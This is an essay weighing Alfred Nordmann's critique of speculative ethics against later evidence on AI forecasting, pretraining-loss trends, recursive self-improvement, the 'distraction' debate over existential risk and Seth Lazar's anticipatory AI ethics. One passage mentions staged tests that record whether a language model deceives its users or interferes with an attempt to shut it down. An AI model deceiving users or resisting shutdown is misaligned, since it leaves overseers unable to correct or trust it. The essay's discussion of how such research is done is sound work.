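Even silent speech requires the user to put a thought into words, and the electrodes pick up signals related to saying those words, not thought in general. So the science that Nordmann said was missing is still largely missing, and he was right that refining the methods of 2006 would not lead to speech. But he did not address whether other approaches could work, and the engineers found a signal that let them do without that science.

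### Predictions from a drop of blood

Nordmann's other example is the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many measurements on one drop of blood. Visionaries expected a second Moore's Law to transform diagnosis, and ethicists had begun to worry that physicians would routinely tell patients about future diseases that nobody could cure. Nordmann answers that more measurements are of little use without great advances in pathology, physiology and systems biology, and that doctors already have more data than they can put to good use.

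Theranos, an American company, made the best-known attempt to sell the vision. It promised hundreds of tests from a finger prick, but its machines could not perform them reliably, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Useful blood tests have come by the longer path that Nordmann described. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The test measures two proteins that researchers had linked to the disease over decades, and the agency cleared it only for people over 55 who already had symptoms, not for predicting disease in healthy people.

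However, the ethical problem that Nordmann dismissed had been real for years by 2008. After geneticists identified the gene for Huntington's disease in 1993, a DNA test could show that a healthy person would almost certainly develop it, and physicians had nothing to slow it down. Clinics had to decide whom to test, how to break the news and what to tell relatives. Nordmann had a good argument against predicting a Moore's Law for blood analysis, but it did not justify dismissing a problem that existed without one.

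### Forecasts of AI

The recent record of AI forecasting counts against a general distrust of trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, greatly underestimated the pace of progress, as did the general public. AI researchers did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

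Todd also explains his own forecasting errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, he had forecast a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. In this case, "mindlessly" extending the latest curve would have produced a more accurate forecast than thinking carefully and hedging.

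But these forecasts covered a year or two and mostly concerned a single measure, whereas Nordmann was attacking forecasts that covered decades and extended into other fields. Todd's record provides little evidence about forecasts of that kind. One prediction in it did extend from test scores to the wider economy, and most forecasters, including Todd, were correctly cautious, expecting no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

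A popular chart of AI performance on tests also matches real work poorly. The research organisation METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that even on the tests, raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

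Pretraining loss is another measure for which a smooth curve can mislead. A language model first learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line for nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017 instead of 0.117.

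Extending the new line very far would also be a mistake, since this kind of loss cannot go below zero. The change of slope may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this reading, the company fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would be a small overhang of the kind the Foresight Institute imagined, and progress would then slow again.

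The loss curve does not track what AI can do either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, in which models learned to reason through problems, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect that training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general index of capability as 127 and 149. A forecaster who trusted the loss curve in 2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, because the curve was drawn for the old method and, as with the brain implants, the method had changed.

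### Self-improvement without a trend

All this hardly affects the central idea of the singularity. As TomC points out in a comment under Nordmann's essay, a history of accelerating technology is evidence for a singularity, but a singularity doesn't require it. If engineers can build a machine that designs a better machine, change could become extremely fast even after centuries of steady or slowing progress. Nordmann mentions machines that "perfect themselves" in his second paragraph but never returns to them.

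One of the main arguments in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement requires more research than the last. His evidence includes Moore's Law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that maintaining the steady doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad expects improvements in machine intelligence to require increasing effort too. He adds that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part.

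Whether this prevents a singularity depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast AI's capacity for research grows. Suppose AI can do twice as much research each time it doubles in ability. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it takes 3/2 = 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as much, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long, and progress speeds up. With a first doubling of one year, the total time for any number of doublings then stays below 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 years, until some physical limit intervenes. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The chip data show that difficulty rises, but not that it would rise faster than machines' research effort, because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes could also slow progress, since AI researchers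 who have to wait for experiments or computing power may not get twice as much done.

The first relevant measurements come from METR's study of the AI company Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no strong diminishing returns. If METR is right, the rising difficulty of research has not yet cancelled out the extra research effort.

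The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offered a rival explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason and before AI could have helped much with the research. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but showed a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it adopted the same technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support. Three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which the new training had not focused on. Self-improvement of the kind that leads to a singularity would make progress faster with each round, whereas a single new technique would raise the rate of progress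 once and then leave it constant, but Anthropic's faster period has lasted only about a year.

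## Scarce attention and the debate about AI risk

In the 2007 paper, Nordmann separately argues that ethical concern is "a scarce resource" that "must not be squandered on incredible futures", especially when they distract from developments already under way. This argument applies even to people who consistently treat such futures as hypothetical, because an ethicist who lectures on immortality spends time on it even if the lecture never assumes it will happen.

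Nordmann thought ethicists were neglecting deep-brain stimulation, new materials and "smart environments", in which networked computers and radio tags influence how people decide and interact. He wrote that smart environments were within technical reach and so had an urgent claim on attention. In the 2008 essay he also complains that debate is being diverted, but he does not describe concern as scarce. He does not try to show in either text that attention was actually diverted. Hansson later took a similar view in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* He thinks unrealistic scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and can do harm if they draw attention away from more urgent issues.

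### Unlikely but severe outcomes

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever protects or creates the most value, whether it is current or remote. She argued that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a severe enough outcome even when it is highly unlikely.

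The editors of a 2007 collection on nanoethics had similarly argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. In 2009, Nordmann and Rip answered both arguments by appealing to opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by spending their time on one thing instead of another. They thought ethicists were giving up too much. For example, remote monitoring of patients was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals, but nanoethicists had given it relatively little attention. By this stage the two sides agreed on more than they admitted, since both wanted to compare the value of different uses of ethicists' time.

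That comparison needs one more term than the formula for the probability of an outcome:

benefit of the work = P(if) × loss if it happens × share of the loss that the work prevents

Suppose a device already in hospitals harms 1,000 patients, and a year's work would prevent a tenth of that harm, sparing 100 people. Now suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of harming a million people. If a year's work today would prevent one thousandth of that harm, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 10 people spared. If it would prevent one fiftieth, the expected benefit is 200. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how much such early work can achieve, and not only on how severe the outcome would be.

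Roache deliberately left out Nordmann's other two arguments, that if-and-then reasoning makes remote scenarios look more probable than they are, and that it raises unintelligible questions. She thought that neither was a compelling case against speculation by itself, and that the problem of unintelligibility arguably did not exist. She was probably right about unintelligibility, but her own position needs the argument about probability, because comparing expected benefits requires an accurate estimate of P(if). When the loss is as large as human extinction, even a small exaggeration of P(if) can make the scenario outweigh every present problem on the list.

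### Whether one worry drives out another

Critics revived the charge of distraction in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. This time they objected to talk of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

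In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, letting companies frame the debate around the future, and turning legislators towards hypothetical systems. The researchers accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but argue that ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, but its point about causes is sound.

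Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from the harms AI already causes. Between February and June 2024, the two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every group. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

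Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. People who had just read these headlines still thought immediate harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe.

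One result favours Nordmann's side. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 (unadjusted P = 0.45). This implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. But the third experiment had no British participants, and British readers might react differently.

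Ratings are also a poor way to detect scarcity, because a person can give every risk ten out of ten but can't spend the same hour on all of them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes and to sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but they judge the distraction claim on the ratings alone. Nordmann was complaining mainly about ethicists, whose working hours are limited in a way that a reader's capacity for worry may not be. The experiments did not measure how ethicists divide their time or funders their money.

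Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype, has nevertheless given up the distraction argument for both public opinion and policy. In comments that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes, he wrote that he had been wrong about public opinion and had changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared. He also thought the fear had not come true for the coalitions that influence policy. The people who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harms were generally unwilling to work together, but he saw many examples of each group benefiting from the other's efforts, starting with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

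That order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more remote dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were the best way to address present harms.

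Grants from the same period show no collapse in support for work on those harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year). In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows what these funders would have given if extinction had never been in the news, and a few grants are weak evidence about academic research. But critics who say that money has moved should be able to give examples.

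The prospect of extinction may not even hold people's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth.

### Nordmann's critique in a review of AI risk

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's critique to the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They cite his phrase about foreshortening the conditional and ask what makes the futures described in this literature seem plausible. They found 233 records in the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science. Removing duplicates left 188, checking the abstracts left 110, and closer reading left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

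Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, or move without much explanation from AI to a vaguely defined "artificial general intelligence". Many also attach probabilities and dates to events that nobody knows how to model. The reviewers argue that this makes guesses look objective. They also find that almost none of the papers discuss the material, economic and political conditions on which AI depends, such as chips, data centres, investment and ownership. Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis is one of the few exceptions. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

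As a remedy, they offer readers a checklist, with questions such as whether an author treats a catastrophe as a calculable event, deals with infrastructure and regulation, or has a financial interest in drawing attention to AI. More generally, they want attention to shift from the worst possible consequences to the features of present-day AI and the surrounding society that would have to exist before those consequences could follow. This is good advice whatever one thinks of the risk. Anyone whose forecast requires vastly more computing power should explain who will build the chips and supply the electricity, because both belong to the "if" on which the forecast depends.

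The finding is less reliable as a judgement on the whole debate. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries without peer review dominate the discussion, but leave them out because they expect better arguments in indexed journals. This excluded *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote at length about power supply, chip production and the security of laboratories. The search terms included "existential risk" and "human extinction", so the search could easily have missed a paper on export controls for chips. The reviewers admit that their databases miss some relevant views, though they mention this as a gap in the coverage of critics.

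The search took place on 27 September 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the papers could not take account of the progress that followed. An omission also doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. An author who ignores chips and money leaves open whether they will hold AI back or turn out to be plentiful.

The review's account of the politics is harder to defend. According to the review, Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen had dismissed fears of such risk in a widely read 2023 essay, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

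### Lazar's defence of anticipation

The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts several of the criticisms but still thinks that ethicists must look ahead. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he defends anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's ethical problems before it is widely used, in order to shape it. He agrees that much writing about existential risk is deterministic, because it derives humanity's fate from the properties of a machine and ignores the world around it. He also objects that people who consider only the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the more likely worlds in which humanity survives but society changes irreversibly.

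Lazar thinks anticipation is especially valuable under four conditions:

- the technology is progressing rapidly
- the gap between a discovery and its use throughout society could be short
- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad
- people have levers with which to influence the outcome in advance

He considers the first condition clearly true of AI. He recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow and brittle skills, and less than three years later there were general-purpose models. He concedes that the second condition is contentious, since new technologies often spread slowly. But AI companies already own or finance much of the software that everyone else uses, so an update can bring a new model to billions of people. For the third, he mentions much faster economic growth, the transformation of work, and computer networks that nobody can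 defend. As for levers, AI developers can change the system, and ethicists can also influence which products the developers build.

His main example of success is bias in machine learning. He argues that researchers exposed the problem and proposed remedies in time, so the harm from discriminatory algorithms has been less severe than the early literature suggested. He does not measure how much harm the researchers prevented. The example also fits Nordmann's argument, because one of the best-known studies of this kind, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested software that companies were already selling.

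To limit speculation, Lazar introduces a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Within it, he recommends conditional projections rather than predictions. The ethicist assumes that AI has gained some capability and asks which hazards and opportunities it would create in roughly today's society. For example, if language models became agents that could carry out long tasks unsupervised, they would enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have great power over their users, and would probably concentrate that power further. Lazar presents this as one tendency that designers and regulators could counteract, and does not claim that it will prevail.

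He thinks that such projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", and adds that an accurate description of a remarkable technology may sound like hype. The first claim is too strong. Other people can drop the "if" when they repeat an ethicist's carefully worded projection, and even a careful discussion can make a prediction seem more credible, as Nordmann and Rip had warned.

Lazar says the complaint about distraction is "wrong on every level". How much attention an issue gets depends partly on the political skill of its advocates, and only evidence can show whether one cause takes attention from another. Future harms might also be morally worse than present ones, and someone has to look ahead to find out. These arguments work well against the claim that attention is always zero-sum. They are weaker against the narrower complaint about how an ethicist spends the working week, although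 Lazar's conditions are a reasonable way to decide that.

### Nanotechnology and AI on the same test

Lazar contrasts AI with nanotechnology, where he says ethicists had only a "nominal ability" to improve the outcome. Separating molecular manufacturing from ordinary nanomaterials makes the contrast clearer.

| | Molecular manufacturing in 2007 | Nanomaterials in 2007 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
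| Rapid progress | Mostly theory and simulation | Yes | Yes |
| Short gap before wide use | Perhaps, if the machines could copy themselves | Some products already on sale | Often, through software updates |
| Wide range of outcomes | Extremely wide, from abundance to "gray goo" | Narrower, with toxicity the main worry | Extremely wide |
| Levers | Few beyond funding decisions | Safety tests, factory rules, chemicals law | Training, product design, regulation |
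| Working systems to study | None | Yes | Yes, but not the most advanced ones imagined |

Molecular manufacturing did about as well as AI on the range of outcomes and the speed of its spread, but only on the assumption that the technology works. An enthusiast can therefore meet both conditions by describing a sufficiently powerful machine. The conditions about progress and levers are harder to meet through imagination alone, because they concern what people can do now. In this respect, Lazar's test is close to Nordmann's demand that ethicists examine the present before they debate the future. Lazar is right that ethicists could do little to redesign a nanofactory, but his remark does not apply to nanomaterials, where toxicologists and regulators had practical ways to reduce harm.

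The New Atlantis contrasted nanoethics with bioethics, which began from existing practice. AI ethics now resembles bioethics in this respect because it has working systems to study. Researchers can give a language model a staged task and record whether it deceives its users or interferes with an attempt to shut it down. Nobody could run a comparable test on a nanofactory, so arguments about gray goo could not be checked against results.

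Still, a test on today's models is evidence about a superintelligence only if the two are sufficiently alike. Lazar takes up this problem in discussing transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes almost every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He thinks looking beyond the technological horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, but suspects that transformative AI lies within that horizon. He sees a non-trivial chance that it will arrive within a decade, probably from today's leading companies and with an architecture substantially similar to that of existing models. He also considers the large-scale institutions of the world it would enter comparatively stable.

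That last assumption is of limited use to him. We may be able to learn a good deal about the first effects of transformative AI by studying present institutions, but by Lazar's own definition it would soon change them. He recognises that the work becomes riskier at this point and suggests several ways of doing it. One is to identify which existing theories would fail. For instance, most political philosophy assumes that persons are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another, and neither assumption would hold for software agents that could copy themselves or merge. He also sees a place for whole theories of a society with transformative AI, provided that they explain how such a society could develop from the present one.

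Lazar's most cautious method is to criticise the future that an AI company says it wants. Even if a company built a superintelligence that was safe and did what people asked, citizens could lose control of their common affairs by handing every decision to it. He asks whether companies with this aim have considered how a democratic public would keep control. This is very close to the vision assessment that Nordmann recommended in 2007. Nordmann could put Lazar's question to a company without believing that superintelligence is coming, because the company is already spending money on trying to build it.
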